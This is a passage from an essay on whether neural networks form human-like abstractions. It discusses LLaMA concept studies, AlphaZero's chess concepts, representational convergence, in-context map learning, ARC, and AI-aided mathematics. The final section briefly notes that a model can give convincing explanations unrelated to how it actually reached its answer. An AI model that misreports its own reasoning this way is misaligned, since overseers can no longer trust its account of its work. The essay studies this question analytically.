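A language model's concepts can resemble ours closely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied LLaMA3-70B, a language model that had learned only by predicting text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word. After 24 examples of the task, it gave exactly the right word for 89% of the descriptions. The researchers then compared the activations that the descriptions produced with human judgements:

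| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Older word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two concepts are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three | 52% | 43% |
| Sorting things into categories such as food and animals | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would score 33% on the second test, and people disagree with each other often enough that no method could score much above 68%. The activations also helped predict the brain activity of three people looking at pictures of the things described. The predictions worked in much of the visual cortex, especially in areas that respond to faces, bodies or places.

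The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also learn about colour mainly by inference, and that their knowledge of it differs markedly from sighted people's.

These results don't tell us where the model's concepts came from. A model that had merely picked up its writers' distinctions would also agree with people about which things are alike. The weakness on colour and texture is what we would expect if a model can take from text only what people put there. This suggests an argument from inheritance:

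1. The text that a language model learns from already contains the distinctions that people draw.
2. If a learner's data already contain a distinction, finding it in the learner doesn't show that the learner worked it out.
3. So finding a human concept in a language model doesn't show that the model worked it out.

This is a good argument about where the concept came from, but it doesn't show that the concept isn't really the model's. People also take most of their concepts from others, as with purgatory, and a model's processing can rely on a copied concept as much as on one the model found itself.

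Copying an abstraction is a matter of degree. A language model's training text contains the word "furniture" many times, but probably no list of everything the word covers, so the model has to work out whether a piano stool counts. A child who has heard three dogs called "dog" has to do something similar with a fourth. In both cases, other people supply the word and some examples, and the learner works out much of what the word covers.

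### Chess without human games

To test whether human-like abstractions can arise without human examples, researchers need a network trained without such examples. The best-studied case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and became far stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues chose it for *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) because earlier networks with human-like concepts had all learned from human-made data, and many had human categories as their labels.

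AlphaZero's network receives a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore continuations and choose a move. The network starts with random weights, and people supply the rules but no human games or advice. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games.

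McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to read human chess concepts from the network. Some of their labels came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose formulas encode human chess knowledge, and the rest came from code they wrote for 116 more concepts. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player has two bishops, while others were scores for things like king safety or piece mobility. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and did this at many points during the network's training.

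For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, so any later success could only come from something the network had learned. They usually still did badly for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that point in training, accuracy rose quickly with depth through the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off.

A probe can't show that the network uses what it finds, so McGrath and colleagues also looked at the network's output. They predicted its estimate of the result from nothing but the pieces on the board:

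$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

Each $d$ is the difference between the two players' counts of one type of piece (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens), and each $w$ is a weight fitted to the data. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Chess books usually value a knight or bishop at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights had come close to these values, although nobody had given them to AlphaZero.

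This evidence is still correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, but because it concerns the network's output, it can help distinguish concepts the network may use from those it only represents. One Stockfish score, for imbalances between the two sides' pieces, could be read from the early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting the network's estimate. The network apparently represented this information without using it to judge positions.

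Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the study's authors, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He found that the version from 16,000 steps misjudged piece values, the version from 32,000 steps judged them well, and later versions mainly improved at judging attacks on the king. In the fitted formulas, too, piece values mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important later.

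People invented chess, so some of these concepts are less independent of us than they seem. Whether a king is in check, for example, follows directly from the rules. But a queen's value of nine pawns isn't written in the rules. It follows from how the pieces move and what counts as winning, and AlphaZero had to find it by playing, much as the addition network had to find that its symbols lie on a circle. A network can therefore acquire human-like abstractions without copying them from people, although this doesn't show that a language model did so in any particular case.

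AlphaZero reached these abstractions by a different route from human players. Nearly all recorded chess games from before 1800 began with the same pawn move, and players slowly added alternatives. The entropy of first moves, a measure of their variety, rose from 0.33 bits to 1.87 bits by the end of the 20th century. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits, giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, and narrowed them down to 2.86 bits.

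AlphaZero's abstractions also diverged from ours in places. As it got stronger, Stockfish's score for threats first became easier to read from the network and then harder. McGrath and colleagues used a method that splits activations into parts without human labels, and could not explain most of the parts in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in a chess-playing transformer. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper layers.

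Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. That is possible, but a network also doesn't have to keep a concept in its activations after using it to choose a move. Researchers can show that a network has abstractions people lack only by finding one.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to do this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023). They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught to another player, who can then use it in new positions.

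Their method starts from AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. For each case they looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates the two:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in a worse line. The condition must hold at every step, so the direction should correspond to something that AlphaZero's plan increases or preserves. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favoured directions that involve few neurons.

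Many directions will meet such a condition by accident, or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each candidate direction to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This student chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained it on some of the positions matching the direction and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, helped much less. Their requirements for the student ruled out 97.6% of the candidates.

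The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. At one late layer, the activations for positions from AlphaZero's games spread over 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for grandmasters' games. This removed 27% of the remaining candidates. But the test compares a concept with what people have played, and a grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up in games.

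Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without any explanation or any sign of which puzzles belonged together. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

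| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster would have chosen in the first place. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so the move that looks wasted helps White. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two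 of four afterwards. The grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" and "not natural".

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because the sample is small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. Some of the new puzzles may also have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than the particular concepts. Showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have tested this, as the control did for the machine student.

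Schut and colleagues also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, or what makes them a single concept for AlphaZero. The machine student's progress suggests that the puzzles share something, but they could share several things at once. The evidence best supports the conclusion that AlphaZero's play contains teachable ideas that top players had missed. It is less certain that each direction corresponds to one abstraction.

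Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this standard, AlphaZero's ideas could become human concepts, as "smartphone" did. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human concepts and others. What a network has learned for one human task often helps with another, which suggests that it has some of our concepts. But errors such as labelling a panda "gibbon" are evidence against this, and some networks rely on texture patterns that do predict the label but that people never use. If Freiesleben's conclusion is right, a single network can contain abstractions of both kinds, and finding one kind is little evidence about the rest.

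### Why different learners might agree

An extra rook usually still matters 30 moves later, while the exact square of a knight seldom does. This may be why people and AlphaZero both keep track of how many pieces each side has. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general version of this idea, called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. He proposes that whatever information about a system matters far away can be summarized much more briefly than the whole system, that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and that people use these summaries in everyday thought.

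"Far away" can mean far in space, in time or along a chain of causes. If $X$ is the complete state of a system and $Y$ is something distant, a summary $f(X)$ is good enough when

$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X))$$

so that someone who knows the summary gains almost nothing from the other details.

Take two stars of mass 1, each one unit from the point midway between them, and a planet on the line through both stars at a distance $r$ from that point. If we choose units that make the gravitational constant 1, the stars' combined pull on each unit of the planet's mass is

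$$\frac{1}{(r-1)^2} + \frac{1}{(r+1)^2}$$

The summary treats the pair as one star of mass 2 at the midpoint, which gives $2/r^2$:

| Distance | Exact pull | Pull from the summary | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.111 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.02061 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.00020006 | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

At a distance of 100, a person or a network gains almost nothing by tracking the two stars separately, so both learners have a reason to represent the pair as one body. At a distance of 2, both have a reason to represent each star separately.

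The example also shows how much the best summary depends on the learner's situation. In the orbit experiments, the number of past positions a network could use determined whether it favoured the ellipse or the force, both of which were workable summaries. Separate learners can also settle on different options when neither is better. Masters consider two replies to a famous chess opening about equally good. AlphaZero gave one of these replies a probability of about 90% in two training runs, and favoured the other almost as strongly in two other runs.

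These cases count against the view that every learner will find the same natural set of abstractions. They are compatible with the weaker view that the world can be summarized well in only a limited number of ways, and that a learner's data, memory and task determine which it finds. The weaker view is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any two learners will agree on some abstractions and disagree on others.

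### Do better networks become more alike?

If the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, networks that learn separately should become more similar as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that this is happening. The title alludes to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The paper compares pictures and text to those shadows, and suggests that networks trained on either are converging on the same statistical model of the reality behind them.

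They can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the networks may have different sizes and arrange things differently. They compare neighbours instead. Suppose a vision model's three nearest neighbours for a photo of a ferry are photos of a cruise ship, a harbour and a bridge. A language model processes the captions of the same photos, and its three nearest neighbours for the ferry's caption are the captions for the cruise ship, the harbour and a bus. The two models share two neighbours out of three, which gives 0.67. The score is the average over all $n$ items,

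$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in each model.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures the vision models represented as similar. To explain these results, they propose that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

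The inheritance argument also applies here. Even when a vision model is trained only on pictures, without captions, people decided what to photograph, and people wrote the captions in the test to describe its pictures. Two models may therefore match because they learned from records that people made for similar purposes. Huh and colleagues' results contain a sign of this influence. Vision models trained on pictures together with captions matched the language models better than other vision models did, and the match got worse when further training taught them to sort pictures into fixed classes.

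*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity it finds between language models to shared data and shared design. It compares models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes in the similarities between all pairs of items rather than just the nearest neighbours. Models with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the trained models' 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the design that all these models share, and training made them less alike. But the result can't rule out a role for the world, because text partly reflects the world's structure, and models that share the statistics of text will share that structure too.

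The measurements have been controversial. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. With a fixed number of items, wider activations give a higher CKA score by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by luck.

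To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's items, so that the activation for the ferry might be paired with the caption for a bus. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. They repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above the level usually found in shuffled data. The neighbour score needs little correction because its chance value is $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items.

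After the correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Networks were still similar in which items they placed near each other, even across pictures and text, but not in how far apart those items were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on local relationships. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only when similarity is measured by comparing neighbours.

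Later work disputes how much the correction shows. Gröger and colleagues' local measures compare relations such as "nearer than", while their global measures compare distances, so the two differ in more than scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore tests relations and distances separately at both scales, and finds more convergence in relations ("Structure over Geometry", in its subtitle). *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for the best match between layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question.

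*From Plato to Aristotle* also answers the criticism that networks share only coarse structure, which is based on their neighbours matching less well in larger collections. In a collection of 1,000 pictures, a ferry's ten nearest neighbours may include all kinds of boats. In a collection of a million, all ten may be ferries, and the two networks would have to match on much finer differences. The score can therefore fall even if the networks match as well as before on boats in general.

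Even if networks agreed perfectly, we still wouldn't know what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the problem of whether a frog's internal state stands for flies or for flies and bees. We can't settle such questions with a similarity score, because it only compares one network with another. If we trained a hundred wolf classifiers on the same 20 pictures, their internal states would probably be very similar, and they would all respond to snow.

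There is also a dispute about what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks arrange things in similar ways, but objects that Huh and colleagues' "reality" is a probability distribution over events. A distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't become more and more like it. Huh and colleagues do have a more precise proposal, which is that similarity inside the network reflects how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

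$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If it rains in 10% of hours, thunders in 1%, and does both in 0.8%, rain and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of 8.

The world and people's records of it have different statistics, which makes it possible to separate the two. People write about plane crashes far more often than about safe landings, so planes are linked to crashes much more strongly in text than in the world. A model that had learned only the statistics of text would reproduce that strong link. A model that had used flight schedules, accident reports and insurance prices to correct for this bias would link them more weakly, and it would have learned something that most of its sources got wrong.

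## Applying an abstraction and forming a new one

A model that corrected its sources' bias about plane crashes would have worked that out during training. AlphaZero also learned its piece values during training, as Othello-GPT did its representation of the board. Once training ends, a network can keep using such abstractions even if it can't form new ones. Such a network can therefore meet the use, boundary and origin criteria and still fail the acquisition criterion.

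### Two route-planners with the same map

Wu argues that a system can use a map perfectly without being able to make one. Wu compares two route-planners that store the same map of six locations as a table showing which pairs are connected by a passage. Suppose the passages run harbour–market, harbour–mill, market–school, market–church, school–station and mill–station.

Both planners find routes by breadth-first search. Starting from the harbour, the search first lists every place one passage away, the market and the mill. It then lists every new place one passage further on, which adds the school and the church through the market, and the station through the mill. So the shortest route to the station is harbour–mill–station. Because the search reaches places in order of distance, it finds a shortest route on any accurate map of this kind, so we can trust its answers even to questions nobody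 has tested.

Now both planners receive reports about a different town, whose six locations have the same names. The reports state, for each of the 15 possible pairs, whether a passage connects them. One planner writes the reports into a new table. The other ignores them and keeps its old table. In symbols, each planner has a way of answering questions and a way of handling reports:

$$\text{answer} = v(r, x)$$

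$$r_{\text{new}} = U(r, d)$$

Here $r$ is the stored map, $x$ is a question, $d$ is a set of reports, $v$ is the search procedure and $U$ is the updating procedure. The planners differ only in $U$. For the planner that ignores reports, $U(r, d) = r$.

A question about the old map involves only $v$ and $r$, so the two planners have to give the same answer. For each of the 15 pairs, we could ask whether a passage connects the two places, whether any route does, and which route is shortest. These 45 questions would cover everything there is to ask about the old map, and we still couldn't distinguish the planners. But if the new town has no passage between the mill and the station, a single question about that passage is enough to tell them apart.

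### Six rules for the same devices

Wu's other example involves devices that may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, which makes 16 possible kinds of device. One of six rules determines which devices belong to a category. Wu lists six devices whose classification reveals the rule, but three well-chosen ones are enough:

| Rule for belonging to the category | Device with gate, shield and charge | Device with trigger and gate | Device with gate and charge |
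|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | no | no | no |
| Trigger or gate, and also charge | yes | no | yes |
| Trigger and no shield | no | yes | no |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | no | yes | yes |
| Charge and no shield | no | no | yes |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | yes | yes | yes |

No two of the six rules give the same three answers, so a system that knows the rules can find the right one from these devices and then classify the other 13 kinds.

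Suppose two systems start with the rule "trigger and charge" and apply it perfectly to all 16 kinds. When the category changes, the first system eliminates every rule that conflicts with the new examples, while the second keeps using the old rule. Now suppose the second system can also accept a rule from a description. If someone tells it "trigger or gate, and also charge", it will classify every device correctly. It has acquired a new rule, but it still can't find one from examples, even though the three examples contain enough information.

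A system that can learn from examples may still be bad at choosing them. If it is allowed 16 questions about devices, it could ask about each kind once. It could also ask all 16 about the device with no parts and learn nothing, because that device is outside the category under every rule. A system that finds the rule may also lose it when someone clears its memory at the end of a session.

From these cases Wu draws up five kinds of achievement:

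| What a system does | What this doesn't establish |
|---|---|
| Recognises the same thing in different forms | That it can learn new distinctions from fresh evidence |
| Applies a rule or a map, including to new cases | That it can discover the rule or make the map |
| Takes in new rules from complete descriptions | That it can find rules from examples |
| Finds new rules from sufficient examples | That it can choose informative examples for itself |
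| Keeps and reuses what it learned for some time | That it can keep it longer or use it more widely |

The list isn't a ranking, since one planner might keep a map for years without being able to make one, and another might make an accurate map but lose it an hour later. The right-hand column lists abilities that a system may have but that would need further evidence.

Wu claims only that using a map doesn't guarantee the ability to make one, and a single possible case is enough to show that, even a planner designed to fail. The design would be a problem if Wu were claiming that real networks can't learn new maps. The more serious objection is that few people ever thought the ability was guaranteed. In people the two abilities tend to go together, so someone who reads maps well can probably sketch one. Wu allows this kind of inference when there is independent reason to think the abilities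 are connected. For networks, we would first have to find out how often they are connected.

### Who formed Othello-GPT's board?

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote in the newsletter *The Batch* that the Othello experiments support the conclusion that "LLMs build world models". He linked this to a qualified claim that such models understand the world, and acknowledged that scientists have no agreed test for understanding. Wu puts Othello-GPT in the second row of the table because editing the network's internal representation of the board changed its predicted moves accordingly. That result supports Ng's claim if having a world model means using an internal representation of the board. It doesn't show whether the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples, choose which moves to try, or remember the results.

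Yet something built that board from lists of moves alone, whereas the planner with the fixed table can't turn observations into a map.

Wu answers that we have to specify which system has an ability, when, and with what inputs and resources. The network and its training algorithm together formed a representation of a board from lists of moves. The trained network without the algorithm is a different system and may have lost that ability.

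We can't credit the training algorithm alone with forming the abstraction, because it contains nothing about Othello and could equally have trained the network to add. We can't credit the finished weights either, because they are what the training produced. We rarely have to make this choice with people, because the brain that uses a concept also contains the mechanisms that learned it. An exception is someone who loses the ability to form new memories. That person keeps many old concepts, and we still say that they learned them, even though we don't expect them to learn the layout of a new hospital.

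The same description seems to fit Othello-GPT. Its representation of the board meets the origin criterion, and learning changed the network itself. Whether the network meets the acquisition criterion depends on whether the training algorithm is still running, and users usually get the model without that algorithm.

### Structure that forms while a model reads

But fixed weights don't rule out learning, because a model's activations change as it reads. Wu cites a 2023 study by von Oswald and colleagues, which showed that attention layers can, using only the activations, carry out steps equivalent to training on a small regression problem. The question is whether ordinary language models form new abstractions this way.

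Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this with a map that no text contained. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They made a list of words by moving randomly around the grid, each time to a word directly above, below or beside the last one. They then gave the list to the language model Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid. After about 1,000 words, the model gave a total probability of roughly 0.9 to the words that could validly come next.

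To see whether the activations also changed, they averaged each word's activations over the last 50 positions and looked at the two directions along which the averages varied most. Plotted this way, the words gradually formed a grid. The researchers also measured how close neighbouring words were, using a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

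Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$. Suppose three words are in a row, apple–car–bird, and each activation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If they are 0, 2 and 1, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5, because apple and car are neighbours but their activations are far apart. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

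The new structure didn't always replace the old one. When the researchers put the days of the week in a shuffled order around a ring, the two main directions still showed the normal week. The shuffled ring appeared in the next two, and with enough examples the model's predictions followed it. Similarly, after people see pictures in an order generated by walking around a hidden graph, brain areas involved in navigation show signs of the graph's structure.

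Conceptual role theory holds that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. By that account, "apple" had a new meaning in Llama for the length of the prompt, but there is a simpler explanation.

### Is the model only copying?

Every step in a random walk goes to a neighbour, so a model can predict valid steps by copying earlier ones. If "bird" came after "apple" before, it can expect "bird" after "apple" again. Park and colleagues calculated how well a model would do if it needed to see a word only once or twice to use it, and neither predicted curve matched Llama's. This rules out those two simple versions of copying, but a less efficient version might improve at a different rate.

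Arditi looked for the copying mechanism directly in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Language models contain attention heads that bring in information about the previous word, and others, called induction heads, that look up what followed the current word earlier in the text. Arditi switched off the strongest heads of each kind among Llama's 1,024 heads and measured the probability the model gave to valid steps:

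| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 |
| 32 strongest previous-word heads | about 0.30 |

Switching off the induction heads made the predictions much worse but left the grid in the activations intact, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions. Switching off the previous-word heads destroyed the grid. Arditi suggests that these heads add a little of the previous word to each word's activation, so averaging over many positions mixes every word with its neighbours. To show that this mixing could produce a grid, Arditi gave the 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round produced a recognisable grid.

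On this account, the grid is a by-product of copying. Arditi acknowledges that the account is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words when the previous-word heads are active from the start. But it still undermines the inference from the plot that the model uses a map. Finding structure in the activations, whether with a plot or a probe, doesn't show that later layers rely on it.

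A better test uses steps that the model has never seen. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned a category of four words to each of 16 grid positions. The walk moved between categories, but the model saw only a random word from each. The researchers left certain word pairs out of the prompt. For instance, "dog" might come before "bread" and "cat" before "cheese", but "dog" never came before "cheese". After a long prompt, Gemma-2-27B gave valid but unseen steps higher scores than invalid ones, though the difference was smaller than for steps it could have seen.

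Copying by category could explain this result, though copying exact pairs can't. The model already represented dogs and cats as similar, so it only had to learn that food words tend to follow animal words. That is still an abstraction formed from the prompt, but it is simpler than a map of the whole grid. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, so we don't know which ones produced the predictions.

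Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) did intervene in *Belief or Circuitry?*. They gave Llama walks on either a grid or a ring, and replaced the final activation from a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt. When they did this in late layers, the model's predictions switched almost completely to the grid, and even favoured grid steps that the ring prompt had never contained. The researchers take this as evidence that the model does more than copy. However, the grid prompt was long enough to contain those steps many times, so its activation may simply have carried over words that the induction heads had already looked up.

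Their other intervention avoids some of this problem. They added the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring prompts. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect. The intervention worked less well for particular steps that the model hadn't seen. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model copies and also represents the overall structure, but the evidence for copying is stronger so far.

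### Using a map formed from a prompt

A real map should also be useful for tasks other than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a walk followed by about ten examples of a rule, such as "go two places down the grid", then had them apply the rule to a new word. Copying from the walk doesn't help, because the walk never goes directly from a word to the one two places below it.

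On the four-by-four grid, the models answered correctly about 40% of the time, although their activations reflected the grid. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates instead of giving a walk, some models scored over 75%. The models even had trouble continuing the walk when it was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, though they did well when it was in their own reply. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that the model has them but they don't affect its answer.

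The researchers also tested reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were almost always right when they were given the coordinates. They often recognised a grid when asked to describe the structure behind a walk, but the test didn't check whether they had put the words in the right places.

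This is an example of Wu's distinction between acquiring something from a description and acquiring it from observations. The Gemini models could use a map described to them but usually couldn't make the same map from a walk. They did find the rule from examples, though, since nobody told them to go two places down. A model's ability to learn from examples can therefore depend on what it has to learn. The models tested are more than a year old, and stronger ones may be able to make the map.

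### Finding a rule from a few examples

The puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) test this ability more broadly. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of inputs and outputs, usually grids of coloured squares, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. One puzzle might require mirroring a shape, and another filling in every closed outline. Wu reports that Beckmann and Queloz use ARC in distinguishing crystallized understanding, which applies a principle learned earlier, from fluid understanding, which finds a new principle while working on a problem. The addition network's rule is an example of crystallized understanding.

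A few examples never determine a rule completely. If 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, the rule may be to double the number, but it may also be

$$y = x^2 - x + 2$$

which gives 8 for an input of 3 instead of 6. A solver has to prefer some rules to others, and does well if its preferences resemble those of the people who wrote the puzzles. Success on ARC therefore depends partly on expectations that the solver already had, which in a language model may come from human text. This doesn't make the achievement unreal, because people also need such expectations, but it makes novelty harder to judge.

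Here too, it is hard to tell which part of a system deserves credit for finding the rule. In one approach that Wu describes, a language model guides the search for short programs, and software tests each candidate on the examples. A program that passes then produces the answer. The system as a whole has found a rule from examples, but the model may have contributed only plausible guesses. Another approach trains the model further while it is solving the test puzzles, so the training algorithm may again deserve some of the credit. Neither approach shows that a system could decide for itself what to investigate, since the puzzles supply the examples, or that it would remember the rule afterwards.

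### New mathematics

Unlike these puzzles, open mathematical problems have no known answer, so a solution can't have been in the training text. A case from November 2026 concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose we want to connect some towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and we know the cost of each possible link. One method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. This gives the right answer, but doubling the number of links more than doubles the time needed to sort them. Computer scientists had found a faster method that relies on random choices. For decades they had been looking for one that makes none and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links.

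Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) give such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Aaronson describes a similar case in another post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. In 2016 he had asked how many copies of an unknown quantum state are needed to predict the results of many measurements. Four researchers came much closer to the known lower limit, and said that ChatGPT 5.6-Sol-Pro had generated the main ideas.

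The spanning-tree method counts as an abstraction because one procedure handles every possible network of links. It also limits the argument from inheritance. The model learned from people what a spanning tree is, and probably learned most of the techniques it used, but it can't have learned the finished method from them because they didn't have it. The result doesn't fit neatly into Wu's table, which isn't meant to be complete. The problem statement specifies what the method must do but doesn't describe the method or give examples of it, so the model had to find a procedure that met the requirements.

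Combining existing ideas is one of the main ways people form new ones, so the model could have formed a new concept even if that is all it did. In graph theory, for example, a tree is a network that is connected and has no loops. Both conditions were already familiar when someone first combined them, but the result was a new concept with its own theorems. If free recombination is a mark of having concepts, as most philosophers think, then a useful new combination counts in the model's favour.

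It is harder to say how much the model contributed. A paper or the prompt may have contained an idea that was one step short of the result, and a model can use such an idea without naming its source. Running the model again without that material would show how much the result depended on it. The number of failed attempts also matters, because a system that produces thousands of bad ideas and one good one has a different ability from a system that usually finds a good one.

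We can also infer very little from the new method about the model's internal states. While working on the problem, the model may have formed a new state that represented the central idea and guided the later steps, as Park and colleagues thought Llama's grid did. Or it may have written the idea down piece by piece in its reasoning, using only familiar features at each step, so that the complete idea existed only in the text. Either process could lead to the same proof, and neither would change the weights, so the model would start its next conversation without the idea unless someone put it in the prompt or trained the model on it.

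## Whether models represent their own reasons

A model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. So when it works through a proof in writing, the text may not show why it took each step, even if it seems to. It is hard to tell partly because we can mean three different things when we say that someone had a reason.

Suppose Mara views a flat with damp walls and turns it down. If the smell put her in a bad mood and she said no without thinking about the walls, the damp was only an *operative reason*, meaning that it produced her answer. If she counted the damp against the flat and the low rent in its favour, so that an even lower rent would have changed her mind, she *weighed* the damp. If she also knows that she turned the flat down because of the damp, and can tell the agent so, she *represents* the damp as her reason. People can weigh something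 without representing it this way. Mara might weigh the damp but later sincerely tell the agent that she turned the flat down because the kitchen was too small.

A consideration is operative in a network if changing the state that carries it changes the output. The network weighs the consideration if that state, in combination with states for other considerations, counts for some answers and against others. The network represents the consideration as its reason only if a further state registers that the consideration produced the answer and can inform a true report. When Stoljar and Zhang require thinkers to respond correctly to their evidence, they require them to weigh considerations, not to report their reasons.

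### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, produces some of its answers. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have memorized this answer, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

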